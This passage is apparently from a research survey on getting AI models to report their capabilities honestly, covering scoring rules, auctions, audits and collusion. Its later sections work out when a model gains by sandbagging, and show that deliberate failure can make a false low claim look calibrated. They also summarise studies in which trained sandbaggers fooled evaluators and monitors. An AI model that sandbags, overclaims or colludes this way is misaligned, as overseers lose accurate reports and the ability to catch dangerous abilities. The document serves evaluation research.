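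The difference between compensated scoring and the pivot mechanism matters most when the principal misjudges the benefit of being chosen. If 0.05 of the benefit remains after the deduction, any model within 22 points of the cutoff can gain by misreporting under compensated scoring. Under the pivot mechanism, for a place worth 1, only models within about 5 points can. A model very close to the cutoff can still profit from any benefit left over.

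### How the schemes performed

Zhou and colleagues tested the schemes on the same 200 search queries as before and gave the models the tool that lists each report's expected payoff but doesn't mark the best one. An exact match means the reports put the same agents in the same places as honest reports would have.

| Scheme | Exact allocation match | Cutoff crossings | Average distance from belief | Reports with the highest payoff |
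|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | 0.0% | 75.3% | 0.325 | 78.3% |
| Compensated scoring | 92.5% | 2.1% | 0.007 | 93.7% |
| Audited pivot mechanism | 85.5% | 0.8% | 0.014 | 86.7% |

Removing the gain from being chosen mattered most. Compensated scoring restored the honest allocation 7 points more often than the pivot mechanism (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5), so the difference is probably real. Fewer agents crossed the cutoff under the pivot mechanism, but both rates are so low that the difference may not mean much. The pivot mechanism can have fewer crossings and still restore the honest allocation less often, because an allocation also fails to match the honest one when two winners swap places or a winner reports too little. The models also seem to have found the pivot mechanism's payoffs harder to use, since they picked a best-paying report less often even when shown the payoffs.

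The case for the pivot mechanism comes from a different test, in which a program instead of a language model chose each report. When the program knew the payoffs exactly, both schemes restored the honest allocation every time. When Zhou and colleagues set the true benefit 5% away from the amount deducted, the rate of exact matches with the honest allocation fell to 46.5% under the pivot mechanism and about 15% under compensated scoring. Random errors in the program's payoff estimates also lowered the rate, to 59.7% under the pivot mechanism and 41.0% under compensated scoring.

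Part of the pivot mechanism's advantage could come from higher stakes, so Zhou and colleagues increased the weight of the score under compensated scoring until the two schemes had the same average range of payoffs. The pivot mechanism still produced fewer reports that changed the allocation, 11.2% compared with 17.2% under compensated scoring. Compensated scoring matched it only at about eight times the original weight, which would make payments based on a small sample of audits far more erratic.

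A principal who sets the benefit should probably start with compensated scoring, which is simpler and which the models handled better. The pivot mechanism looks safer when the benefit is uncertain, but even then it restored the honest allocation less than half the time. Zhou and colleagues tested both schemes only with the payoff tool, so neither result shows what models would do without it. The models could also see their competitors' reports, which bidders in a real market usually couldn't.

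Better calibration was no substitute for removing the benefit of being chosen. In another of the program's tests, the agents first discussed their estimates, which cut their Brier loss from 0.414 to 0.198. The program then chose reports under the accuracy score alone. These reports matched the allocation implied by the improved beliefs on only 2.5% of queries.

### Risk, debt and collusion

Like the scoring rules, all these schemes assume that agents care only about their average payoff. The contract paid by result relies especially heavily on this assumption because the winner can end up owing money. A risk-averse agent, like the models that Barkan and colleagues tested, may turn down such a contract. Suppose an agent minds losing a dollar 2.3 times as much as it values gaining one. A contract that pays $40 for success and charges $60 for failure is then attractive only if the agent's chance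 of success is above about 78%. An agent with a 70% chance is better than B but would under-report to avoid winning.

Some companies couldn't or wouldn't pay the charge. If the principal waives it, over-reporting becomes profitable again. B can claim 0.9, collect $20 if it succeeds and owe nothing if it fails, for an average gain of $12. Porter and colleagues note that fines may be undesirable and say they don't know how to limit the agents' risk. A principal could ask for a deposit before the auction, but this would keep out small companies. The problem doesn't arise in training, because a negative reward costs nobody money.

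Collusion is a more serious weakness, because the winner's terms depend on what the runner-up claims. Suppose one company owns both A and B and has B claim 0. A's contract then pays $100 for success and charges nothing for failure, so A expects $80 instead of $20. The extra $60 comes from the principal, which now keeps nothing. The false claim doesn't reduce B's payment, since the loser receives nothing whatever it reports.

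The accuracy score in the pivot mechanism makes this more expensive but doesn't necessarily stop it. For a task worth 1 with *η* = 1, B's false report costs it 0.36 on average and saves A 0.6, so the company still gains 0.24. Zhou and colleagues list collusion among the problems they leave open. Allowing only one bid per company would block the simplest version, but separate companies could still agree to share the proceeds.

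### Preferences that depend on the prompt

An incentive-compatible auction also assumes that each bidder has settled preferences. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that language models don't have them, because the same model can prefer one outcome under one prompt and the opposite outcome under another. The thesis presents a theorem that, as a result, any auction of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves type, the family the pivot charge comes from, has some set of prompts under which at least one agent does better by lying than by being honest.

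The proof doesn't establish this, because its payment has the wrong sign. It charges an agent more when the others do well, whereas the standard charge rises when the others do badly. Under the standard charge, the lie in the proof lowers the agent's payoff. Guo also concedes that the prompts that cause trouble may be rare in practice.

The underlying worry is still reasonable, though it seems to apply more to the deduction than to the auction. If winning is worth 0.10 to a model under one system prompt and nothing under another, a principal who can't see the prompt might deduct 0.05. Under compensated scoring, the model could then gain by over-reporting by up to 22 points with the first prompt and by under-reporting by up to 22 points with the second. Prompts matter less when the money goes to the company running the model. The company owes $60 after a failure whatever goal its prompt gives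 the model, so it has a reason to write a prompt that produces honest bids.

Guo proposes giving each agent a choice so simple that it can see the best option without reasoning about what the others might do. Guo estimates that GPT-4 would depart from honest play about 16% of the time in such a mechanism and Claude 3 Opus about 13%, but both models are several generations old. Porter and colleagues' contract could take this form. The principal would ask a model whether it accepts a task that pays $40 for success and charges $60 for failure, and a model that cares about its average payoff should accept if its chance of success is above 60%. This resembles the coding contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered, where models mostly chose in line with the chances of success they had stated.

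### Honest bids that are wrong

A contract that pays by result removes the reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't correct an agent that is sincerely overconfident. If B believes its chance of success is 0.9 when it is actually 0.6, B will win the task and lose $20 on average. The loss gives the company behind B a reason to calibrate it, but meanwhile the principal has the wrong agent on the task.

*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) criticizes Porter and colleagues for relying on the performer's own estimate. Even an honest performer may judge success differently from a customer who cares about, for instance, speed or security. Ramchurn and colleagues' scheme combines the performer's estimate with those of others who have dealt with it, and still makes payment depend on the result. An earlier version by the same group did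 not tie payment to the result, and it left agents with strong incentives to over-report. The extra information makes the allocation harder to compute. Allocating 6 tasks among 50 agents took less than a minute, but 8 tasks among 70 agents took hours.

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, use an auction to deal with mistaken confidence but not with dishonesty. Their system, published in July, breaks a problem into parts and asks each candidate model how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that it can do a part. It uses past results to convert that confidence into an estimated success rate, subtracts a penalty for the model's cost and speed, and gives the part to the model with the highest figure. The table compares the auction, with and without the conversion, with using the stronger model alone. (On SPIQA, which asks questions about scientific papers, no single model was stronger throughout,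 and the first row gives the better one's result.)

| | Competition mathematics (AIME) | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Scientific code (SciCode) | Scientific papers (SPIQA) | Visual mathematics (MathVision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 89.5% | 68.1% | 44.2% | 48.2% | 53.3% |
| Auction, raw confidence | 90.0% | 67.5% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 49.3% |
| Auction, converted confidence | 93.3% | 71.9% | 44.4% | 56.9% | 55.3% |

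On four of the five tests, an auction based on raw confidence did worse than no auction, because overconfident models won work they couldn't do. Converting the confidence improved every result, though the gain on the mathematics test was only one problem out of 30.

Agora calls these figures bids, but nobody pays them, and a model loses nothing by claiming too much. The models in the experiments had nothing to gain by winning, so the results don't show how well the system would perform if companies competed for the work. Suppose a model has succeeded at 80% of the tasks on which it claimed 0.95 and half of those on which it claimed 0.7. Its provider could edit the prompt so that it claims 0.95 every time. Agora would then treat every claim as an 80% chance of success, and the model would start winning tasks it fails half the time.

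Where Agora gets reliable feedback, it can update the conversion and would eventually lower the model's converted figures. By then the model would be making the same claim about every task, so its claims could no longer show which tasks suit it. Without reliable feedback, Agora keeps the original conversion and would go on overrating the model. A principal could instead convert the bids and then pay the winner by result, using the runner-up's converted figure to set the terms. The conversion would correct honest overconfidence, and a provider that inflated its model's claims would have to pay for the failures.

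## Checking reports against held-out performance

Every payment described so far depends on an outcome, and a model produces no outcome for a task it isn't assigned. If the principal scores only the tasks it assigns, the model can influence which of its reports are scored. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success. If the principal charges the Brier loss, the model expects to lose 0.24 by getting the task, and it can avoid the charge by reporting 0. If the principal instead pays 1 minus the loss, the model expects 0.76 from getting the task and nothing otherwise, so it gains by exaggerating. Both rules are proper when every report is checked against an outcome, but not when the report determines whether the model gets the task.

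The same gap lets a model mislead a principal about other models. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire one of two developers and rewards experts for improving the current forecasts of each developer's chance of finishing on time. The forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for B. One expert believes A's chance is 70% and agrees about B. If the expert says so, the manager hires B, nobody finds out whether the correction about A was right, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert reports 70% for A but falsely puts B below that, the manager hires A and the expert expects to earn the reward. A model that routes work among other models would be in the same position if its operator scored it only on the models it picked.

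### Giving every model some chance of the task

A remedy comes from research on *decision markets*, in which experts forecast the result of each option before a decision maker picks one. Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule keeps experts honest in such a market if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) prove that honesty is the best strategy if the decision maker gives every option some probability of being picked and divides the score by the probability of the option picked. If an option has probability *φ* and an expected score of *S* before the division, it contributes *φ* × *S*/*φ* = *S* to the expert's expected score. The probability cancels out, so the expert gains nothing by shifting it.

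To apply the rule to self-reports, suppose a model believes it has a 60% chance of success and its only rival reports 65%. With 90% probability, the principal gives the task to whichever of the two reports the higher chance, and with 10% probability to the other. The score is 1 − (*r* − *y*)².

| Report | Chance of getting the task | Expected score on the task | Expected payment, undivided | Expected payment, divided by the chance |
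|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10% | 0.76 | 0.076 | **0.76** |
| 0.70 | 90% | 0.75 | **0.675** | 0.75 |

Without the division, exaggerating multiplies the model's expected payment by about nine. With the division, the model loses 0.01 by exaggerating, which is the Brier penalty for being off by 10 percentage points.

The principal has to assign the task partly at random. Suppose that, after some set of reports, one model has no chance of getting the task. Two experts who disagree only about that model would then expect the same score from any given forecast, so no scoring rule could make each of them strictly prefer its own honest forecast. Chen and colleagues point out that the experts don't need to know the exact chances, as long as they trust that every option has some chance and that the decision maker will divide the scores by those chances.

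Giving some tasks to a weaker model costs money. If a success is worth $100 and the two models succeed 90% and 60% of the time, giving the weaker one a tenth of the tasks costs the principal an average of $3 per task. Cutting its share to 1% reduces the cost to 30 cents, but the principal must then multiply the weaker model's score by 100 whenever it gets a task. The largest possible payment therefore grows without limit as the weaker model's share approaches zero.

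*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns the same rule into tradable contracts. A contract on a model with a 10% chance of being assigned the task pays $10 if the model is assigned it and succeeds. A buyer who thinks the model would succeed 60% of the time values the contract at 0.1 × 0.6 × $10 = $0.60, so the price in dollars still equals the estimated chance of success. Buyers pay in advance, which avoids the unpaid debts that can undermine a contract paid by result.

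Unlike the manager with two developers, a principal using AI models can give the real task to the best model and have the others attempt it on a copy, discarding their work. If an attempt costs $2, testing the losing model on a tenth of tasks costs an average of 20 cents per task instead of $3. This works for a software fix that the principal can run in isolation, but not for a negotiation with a customer.

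Neither version removes the allocation benefit. Chen and colleagues assume that the experts don't care which option wins, but a model may care a great deal. In the example above, a benefit of 0.05 from getting the task would add 0.04 to the expected value of exaggerating, which is four times the penalty. The principal still has to deduct that benefit, as Boutilier proposed.

### Scoring against a stand-in

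Another way to avoid the random choice is to score reports against something the principal will see whichever model it picks. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, have experts forecast a private signal that the principal holds. In their simulation, the signal is positive two thirds of the time for an option that would succeed and one third of the time for one that would fail. An expert who gives an option a chance *p* of success should therefore forecast a positive signal with probability

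⅔*p* + ⅓(1 − *p*) = (1 + *p*)/3

A believed 0.9 chance of success becomes a forecast of 0.63, and a believed 0.6 chance becomes 0.53. The principal scores the forecast against its own signal, converts the forecast back into a chance of success, and picks the best option every time.

For AI models, the signal might be a trusted reviewer's verdict on a short plan for the task. The signal has to carry information about success that the model doesn't already have, and the principal has to know or learn how the signal relates to success. A weak signal weakens the incentive to report truthfully. In this example, misstating *p* by 10 points moves the forecast by only 3.3 points, so the Brier penalty is a ninth of what it would be with real outcomes. A model that can influence the signal, for example by writing a persuasive plan, can make a high forecast come true without being any better at the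 task.

When the principal has no signal, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest paying an expert a share of the principal's profit to supply a signal, or deriving a signal by comparing two experts' reports. Both variants fail if the experts who provide the signal collude with the other experts. Simulated agents trained under the basic scheme did about as well as a statistical model with everyone's information, but none of the agents had an outside reason to lie.

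### Running an audit

An *audit* is a check of a report against an outcome, on a task chosen without regard to the report. It measures *held-out performance*, meaning success on tasks that the model has not seen before and did not choose. A principal could run one like this:

1. Fix the share of tasks to audit before seeing any reports, and collect tasks of the kind the model will really do.
2. Ask the model for a report on every task, and only then draw the audited ones at random.
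3. Have the model attempt each audited task, whatever it reported, with the same prompt, tools and time limit as in ordinary work.
4. Have someone who doesn't know the report grade the result.
5. Compare reports with results, both overall and separately for high, middling and low reports.

The timing of the second step matters because a model that knew in advance which tasks the principal would check could report honestly on those alone. Zhou and colleagues draw their audits this way and include agents that competed for a place and lost, so low reports are as likely to be checked as high ones. The third step requires audited tasks to look exactly like real work, which is difficult with models that recognise tests.

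Checking only the tasks a model wins requires less testing, but it can make an honest model look dishonest. Suppose ten equally able models give honest but imperfect estimates of how well they will do a task, and the task goes to the model with the highest estimate. The winner will often be one that happened to overestimate itself, so winners' results will tend to fall short of their claims.

In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) audited self-reports that were easy to check. They had small open models play Contexto, a game in which players guess a hidden word and learn how each guess ranks by closeness in meaning. The hidden word has rank 1. The models proposed words as part of an automated search and stated the chance that a proposal would rank in the top 100. The researchers graded nearly all of the 12,249 reports using the game's rankings.

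| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Ratio | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 | 0.72 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 | 0.63 |

Gemma was the best at telling good proposals from bad ones, but it had the largest calibration error. An audit that reported only one of these measures would have ranked the models misleadingly. The models gained nothing by exaggerating, so their exaggeration was probably sincere.

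Pan and colleagues also tested whether asking for reports changed the work by running 25 searches with reports and 25 matched searches without them. They found no detectable difference in how many guesses the model needed. The reports didn't become more accurate as the search kept its best proposals, which isn't surprising because the search selected for good words and never changed the model's weights.

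### How many tasks to check

Suppose a model claims a 90% chance of success on each of 50 audited tasks but succeeds 70% of the time. It would fail about 15 tasks, while a model making the same claim honestly would fail about 5. The principal could set the limit at ten failures. The honest model would reach that limit by bad luck in about 2.5% of audits, and the overclaiming model would reach it in 96%.

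A ten-task audit is far less informative. If the principal tolerates up to three failures, the audit wrongly fails the honest model 1.3% of the time but catches the overclaiming one only 35% of the time. Small exaggerations are even harder to detect. A model with a true rate of 85% that claims 90% would fail the 50-task audit only 21% of the time. An audit would need about 440 tasks to catch that model 90% of the time while still failing an honest one only 2.5% of the time.

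When a model's reports vary from task to task, their sum is the number of successes to expect if the model is calibrated, and the sum of *r*(1 − *r*) over the tasks is the variance. For 50 reports of 0.9, the expected number is 45 and the standard deviation is √4.5, or about 2.1. The overclaiming model's 35 successes would be nearly five standard deviations below the expected number.

### When an audit deters

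Detecting exaggeration is useful by itself, because the principal can correct the numbers. Preventing it requires a penalty. Let *g* be what a provider gains by overclaiming, *a* the chance of an audit, *h* the chance that the audit catches the exaggeration and *F* the penalty. Overclaiming then changes the provider's expected profit by *g* − *ahF*, so it doesn't pay if

*a* · *h* · *F* > *g*

Suppose overclaiming earns a provider $200 a month, and the principal runs the 50-task audit on a quarter of its providers each month. The penalty must exceed $200/(0.25 × 0.96), or about $833. Strictly, *h* should be the difference between an overclaiming provider's 96% failure rate and an honest provider's 2.5%, because honest providers risk the penalty too. That raises the minimum to $855, or to about $2,370 with the ten-task audit.

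If the principal's harshest penalty is ending a contract worth $150 to the provider, no amount of auditing will deter a misreport that gains the provider $200, since *a* and *h* can't exceed 1. The condition also depends on the size of the job, so a penalty that deters misreporting on a $200 job may not deter it on a $2,000 one.

A pass-or-fail audit also rarely catches small exaggerations, so a provider can safely claim a little too much. Applying a proper scoring rule to every audited report avoids this, because even a small misstatement lowers the expected score. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) study agents who report their own performance, for instance on a home exam. They find the problem much harder when verification is noisy, and use proper scoring rules to construct truthful schemes that do well without necessarily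 being optimal. Audits of a stated probability are unavoidably noisy, since one failure doesn't prove that a claim of 90% was false.

Audits may also have to reward the effort that an accurate report takes. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade each other's essays and may not bother to read them. With some probability, a teaching assistant grades the same essay and the student's reward depends on how well the two grades agree. Otherwise the student receives a fixed reward. Careful, honest grading is then best whatever the other students do, provided the checks are frequent enough for the expected reward to outweigh the effort. A model may likewise need extra computation to estimate its chance of success on a task well. If that computation lowers its Brier loss by 0.05, the score is worth $1 per point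 and the principal audits 10% of tasks, the better estimate earns an average of half a cent per task. A provider would not spend more than that on the computation unless the principal scaled up the payments.

### Checking only some claimants

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) models a principal who awards a prize to one of several agents and can't use payments, but can check their claims at a cost. One agent is the default. If no other agent claims a value above a set threshold, the default agent gets the prize and the principal checks nobody. Otherwise, the principal checks only the agent with the highest claim, who gets the prize if the claim holds up. For example, a company could use its usual model by default and test a challenger only if it claims a success rate above 85%. A challenger that exaggerates then can't replace the usual model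 without being tested.

When penalties are limited, some randomness may again be necessary. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017), the principal checks the winner after awarding the prize. When there are many agents, the best scheme shortlists everyone whose claim is above a threshold, adds a fraction of those below it, and picks from the list at random. Including weaker candidates gives them less reason to lie. For example, if a false claimant loses 60% of the prize's value, it still keeps 40%, so it gains by lying unless an honest weak candidate has at least 40% of a strong candidate's chance of winning.

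These two schemes suit a principal who worries only about exaggeration, because they assume every agent wants the prize and never check one that claims too little. Both also rely on checks that settle whether a claim is true, so each check of a claimed success rate would have to be a test of perhaps 50 tasks.

### The price of sparse audits

When a principal audits only some tasks, it can keep the average incentive the same by dividing each audited score by the audit rate, as in a decision market. Zhou and colleagues measured how much this increases the variance of payments in their two test settings, web search and the diagnosis of database faults. When 10% of reports were audited, the variance was 15.4 times as high as with full auditing for web search and 30.1 times as high for database diagnosis. The principal audited nobody in 53.7% and 52.9% of rounds, respectively, close to the 53%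 (0.9⁶) expected when six agents each have a 90% chance of escaping an audit.

Zhou and colleagues kept the reports fixed while varying the audit rate, so their figures show how uneven the payments become but not how models would react. A risk-averse provider might refuse to take part, and a model in training would get a noisier signal.

The variance can rise by more than a factor of ten because the principal scales up the whole payment, including any part that hardly varies. If *X* is the payment under full auditing and *a* is the audit rate, the variance under sparse auditing is

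*E*[*X*²]/*a* − (*E*[*X*])²

The first term grows as audits become rarer, even if *X* is nearly constant. The principal can avoid much of this growth by paying a fixed amount every time and scaling up only the difference between the score and that amount. The table shows both methods for an honest model with a 60% chance of success and a score of 1 − (*r* − *y*)². The average payment is 0.76 in all three rows.

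| Method | Audited success | Audited failure | No audit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit everything | 0.84 | 0.64 | – | 0.10 |
| Audit 10%, scale up the whole score | 8.40 | 6.40 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Audit 10%, pay 0.76 and scale up the difference | 1.56 | −0.44 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

The fixed amount must not depend on the model's report, or the model would have a new incentive to misreport. The principal can base the amount on past scores for similar work.

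The principal can easily ensure that every round includes an audit by picking exactly one of the six agents at random. Each agent then has a one-in-six chance of being audited, whatever it reports. The principal should pick only after all six have reported, since an agent with advance notice that it would not be audited could claim anything.

### Grades of evidence for a claim

Many principals will rely on capability claims they have not checked themselves. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, proposes labeling each claim with its source. From lowest to highest grade, the sources are the agent's own claim, performance the routing system has observed in the agent's recent work, verification by a trusted third party, and a result from an outside benchmark. Each label covers one skill, so an agent might have a benchmark result for programming but only its own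 claim for creative writing. Labels also need dates, because a score can become outdated when a provider changes its model.

Prakash simulated assigning tasks to ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which gave them the highest claimed quality. Over 100 tasks, routing by claimed quality produced an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for random choice and 0.95 for routing by verified quality. Routing by claimed quality did worse than random choice because it always picked one of the three agents that overstated their quality, and these were weak agents.

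That result depends on the mix of agents. Prakash varied the share of dishonest agents, the size of their exaggerations and the number of agents. Relying on claims did worse than random choice in 10 of 36 configurations. In most of those 10, at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a moderate or large amount. With few exaggerators or small exaggerations, unverified claims could still be better than no information.

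The case for verified claims is weaker than the simulation suggests. In the "verified" condition, Prakash gave the router each agent's true quality, so the 0.95 reflects perfect information rather than what a real audit would achieve. A test with real models used only ten reasoning tasks and three agents: Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku that was limited to one or two sentences but claimed the highest quality. Sonnet graded all the answers out of 10, including its own. Routing by claims scored 8.90, while random choice and routing by verified quality both scored 9.30. Verification therefore had no measured benefit over random choice, and with ten tasks the 0.40 gap could easily be chance.

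The grades also need care. Performance in recent work covers only the tasks the agent won, so it has the missing-outcome problem unless the router assigns some tasks at random. An outside benchmark avoids this problem, but its tasks may be in the model's training data or differ from the principal's. An audit on the principal's own held-out tasks could be better evidence than any of the four grades. Prakash acknowledges that the proposal doesn't yet include a system for verifying claims.

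### What a passed audit leaves open

A model can pass an audit that compares its average report with its overall success rate and still misreport every task. Suppose it is certain to succeed at 25 of 50 tasks, has a 60% chance on each of the others, and reports 80% on all 50. It should succeed at 40 tasks, as its reports imply, but the principal can't tell which tasks need supervision. Scoring each audited report gives the model a reason to report the two groups differently, because its average Brier loss would fall from 0.16 to 0.12 if it reported 100% and 60%.

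The result also applies only to the kind of work in the audit. A model that reports accurately on short bug fixes may not do so on week-long projects. The way the principal runs the model can also affect how accurate its reports are. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen-3 14B on the same game in two ways. Its calibration error was 0.38 when it ran inside their automated search and 0.42 when it guessed one word after another. Differences in the difficulty of the positions it faced explained only about 40% of that gap.

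Poor held-out results support a model's low report of its capability only if the model tried, because it could have failed on purpose to match the report.

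## When the model fails on purpose to support a low claim

An audit can catch a model that understates its ability if the model tries to solve the audit tasks. Suppose a model can solve 70% of tasks but reports a 30% chance of success on each. In an audit of 50 tasks, its reports imply 15 successes, but it gets about 35, which is about six standard deviations higher.

But suppose the model sandbags by failing four tasks in every seven on purpose. It then succeeds at 3/7 × 70% = 30% of them. The audit finds about 15 successes, so the false report looks perfectly calibrated. A model that exaggerates can't make its results match its claim this way, because it can't solve 95% of tasks just by deciding to.

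### How much the model gives up by failing

Under the combined reward, *y* − (*r* − *y*)², an honest attempt earns *p*² on average, while failing on purpose and reporting 0 earns nothing. Let *b* be what the model gains per task from seeming incapable, in the same units as the reward. Failing and reporting 0 then earns *b* in total, so deliberate failure pays when

*b* > *p*²

| Chance of success if the model tries | Benefit that makes failing worthwhile | The same, with the success bonus doubled |
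|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

A benefit of 0.2 would lead the model with a 0.3 chance of success to fail on purpose, but not the one with a 0.7 chance. This is a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because evaluators want to notice such an ability when it first appears, while success is still rare. A model that can complete one hacking exercise in ten gives up almost nothing by failing them all. Doubling the success bonus adds *p* to the amount a model gives up by failing on purpose, and the proportional increase is largest when *p* is small.

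The benefit of failing on purpose may also come only once, from a decision based on the whole test. Over 50 tasks, the model with a 0.7 chance of success gives up 24.5 points and the one with a 0.3 chance gives up 4.5, so a model loses more by sandbagging on a longer test. But a regulator's test usually doesn't reward success, and when it doesn't, any benefit from failing is enough to make sandbagging worthwhile.

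The model may not have to fail every task. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that solves more than half of them. The model with a 0.7 chance can fail two tasks in seven on purpose, reporting 0 on those and 0.7 on the rest. Its average reward falls from 0.49 to 5/7 × 0.49 = 0.35, so this pays whenever *b* is above 0.14. An audit would compare the two strategies like this:

| Strategy | Average report | Success rate | Brier loss | AUROC |
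|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try everything | 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Fail two in seven on purpose | 50% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Both strategies look perfectly calibrated, and the sandbagger appears to know itself better, because it is certain which tasks it is going to fail.

### Told to fail, trained to fail, or neither

There is good evidence that models can underperform selectively when told to. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that the leading models of the time could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. Li and colleagues later found that in 16–36% of attempts, models could do this without alerting a monitor that read their reasoning, according to a summary in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026).

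The models that underperformed at high rates in *Propensities Please* were also following instructions. Besides the note about the test, the model received a system prompt saying that its goal was to help as many users as possible and that a high score would lead to changes that prevented this. The prompt then told it to underperform covertly. The experiment therefore shows how readily models follow such instructions, but not how often they would underperform without being told to.

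Evidence about models without such an instruction is much thinner. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that some models underperformed on their own initiative, but only in scenarios designed to give them a reason. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but found no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously.

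A model can also hide an ability without having any goal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* points out that a developer might try to train away a dangerous skill but only suppress it. The model would then fail the test and might honestly report that it can't do the task, even though a little more training could bring the skill back.

### A contest between two teams

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a contest to test how well evaluators can detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a secret password. The password let the researchers check the ability each sandbagger was hiding. The red team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to confuse the evaluators.

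A blue team of similar size received the models without knowing which were sandbagging. For comparison, it also had a small model it knew to be honest. The blue team spent 160 person-hours on a first phase, in which it could read transcripts, change prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It spent another 80 on a second phase, in which it could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each honest model.

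| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability, first phase | Blue team's probability, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. (The probabilities are probably more extreme than the team's real opinions, because the rules rewarded confident answers.)

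Reading transcripts had worked in an easier practice round, where one sandbagger made obviously deliberate mistakes. Cedar, however, imitated a weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its work. An automated reader flagged the 49.9% accuracy of Baobab, an honest model, as a possible sign that it was aiming for an unremarkable score. Yew was a copy of the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing. Because it looked larger than it was, the blue team expected more from it and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging.

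Changing the prompt misled the team too. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did, even with irrelevant text such as Bible verses, though the team had expected the right prompt to make a sandbagger's score jump. Asking the models to incriminate themselves didn't help either, because the sandbaggers did so no more often than the honest models. *Did you lie?* (2026) found a similar problem with yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, which had not been trained to sandbag, falsely confessed on 3 of 11 questions, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 6.

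The most promising method in the first phase was the probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but they missed Oak and reacted to the harmless habits, so the blue team didn't rely on them.

AISI's failure to find spontaneous sandbagging is less reassuring given the blue team's difficulties, because a search that misses Cedar could miss other sandbaggers. But the red team had trained Cedar specifically to underperform without having to reason about it. A model that has to work out for itself when and how to fail may leave more evidence. The researchers thought that models of the time probably couldn't reliably sandbag without being detected unless they had special training, though they couldn't guarantee this.

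### Restoring the ability instead

In the second phase, the blue team trained every model except Yew on one correct solution to a task from the test, written by a stronger model, and then tested them again. It didn't have time to train Yew. Cedar then scored at least as high as it had with the password, which convinced the team that Cedar was sandbagging. The team also didn't get to try this training on hacking exercises, the one test where Oak underperformed. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

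Training also raised the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which is one reason the team kept suspecting it. Nearly every model improved enormously at tic-tac-toe, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstration. Even for Oak, the 35-point gain overstated how much ability it had hidden, since the password raised its score by only 13 points.

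When sandbagging is rare, false accusations can outnumber correct ones. Suppose 5 of 100 models sandbag, and an evaluator accuses every model whose score rises by at least 10 points after training. Even if the evaluator catches all five and accuses only a fifth of the 95 honest models, 19 accusations are false and 5 are correct.

The researchers therefore recommended using training to remove sandbagging rather than to detect it. An evaluator deciding on safeguards can use the score after training, whether the model had been sandbagging or learned something from the training. But using the same score to penalize a low self-report would be unfair. If an honest model estimates its chance of success at 50% and then succeeds 60% of the time after training, its estimate was still correct for the model before training.

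The training also has to cover the right task. Training Cedar on one test usually restored its performance on others, because it underperformed broadly, but Oak gained nothing on the hacking exercises from training on other tests. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests restored neither model's performance, although earlier studies had found this method useful.

For open-ended work such as research, perhaps nobody can supply a correct demonstration. Reinforcement learning could replace demonstrations if someone can judge the results, but a model that never tries would produce no successes to reward. The researchers also warn that a model with a goal of its own might perform well whenever it suspects it is being trained and keep sandbagging elsewhere. Their sandbagging models had no such goal, so they may have been easier to restore than one that did.

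### Intervening inside the model

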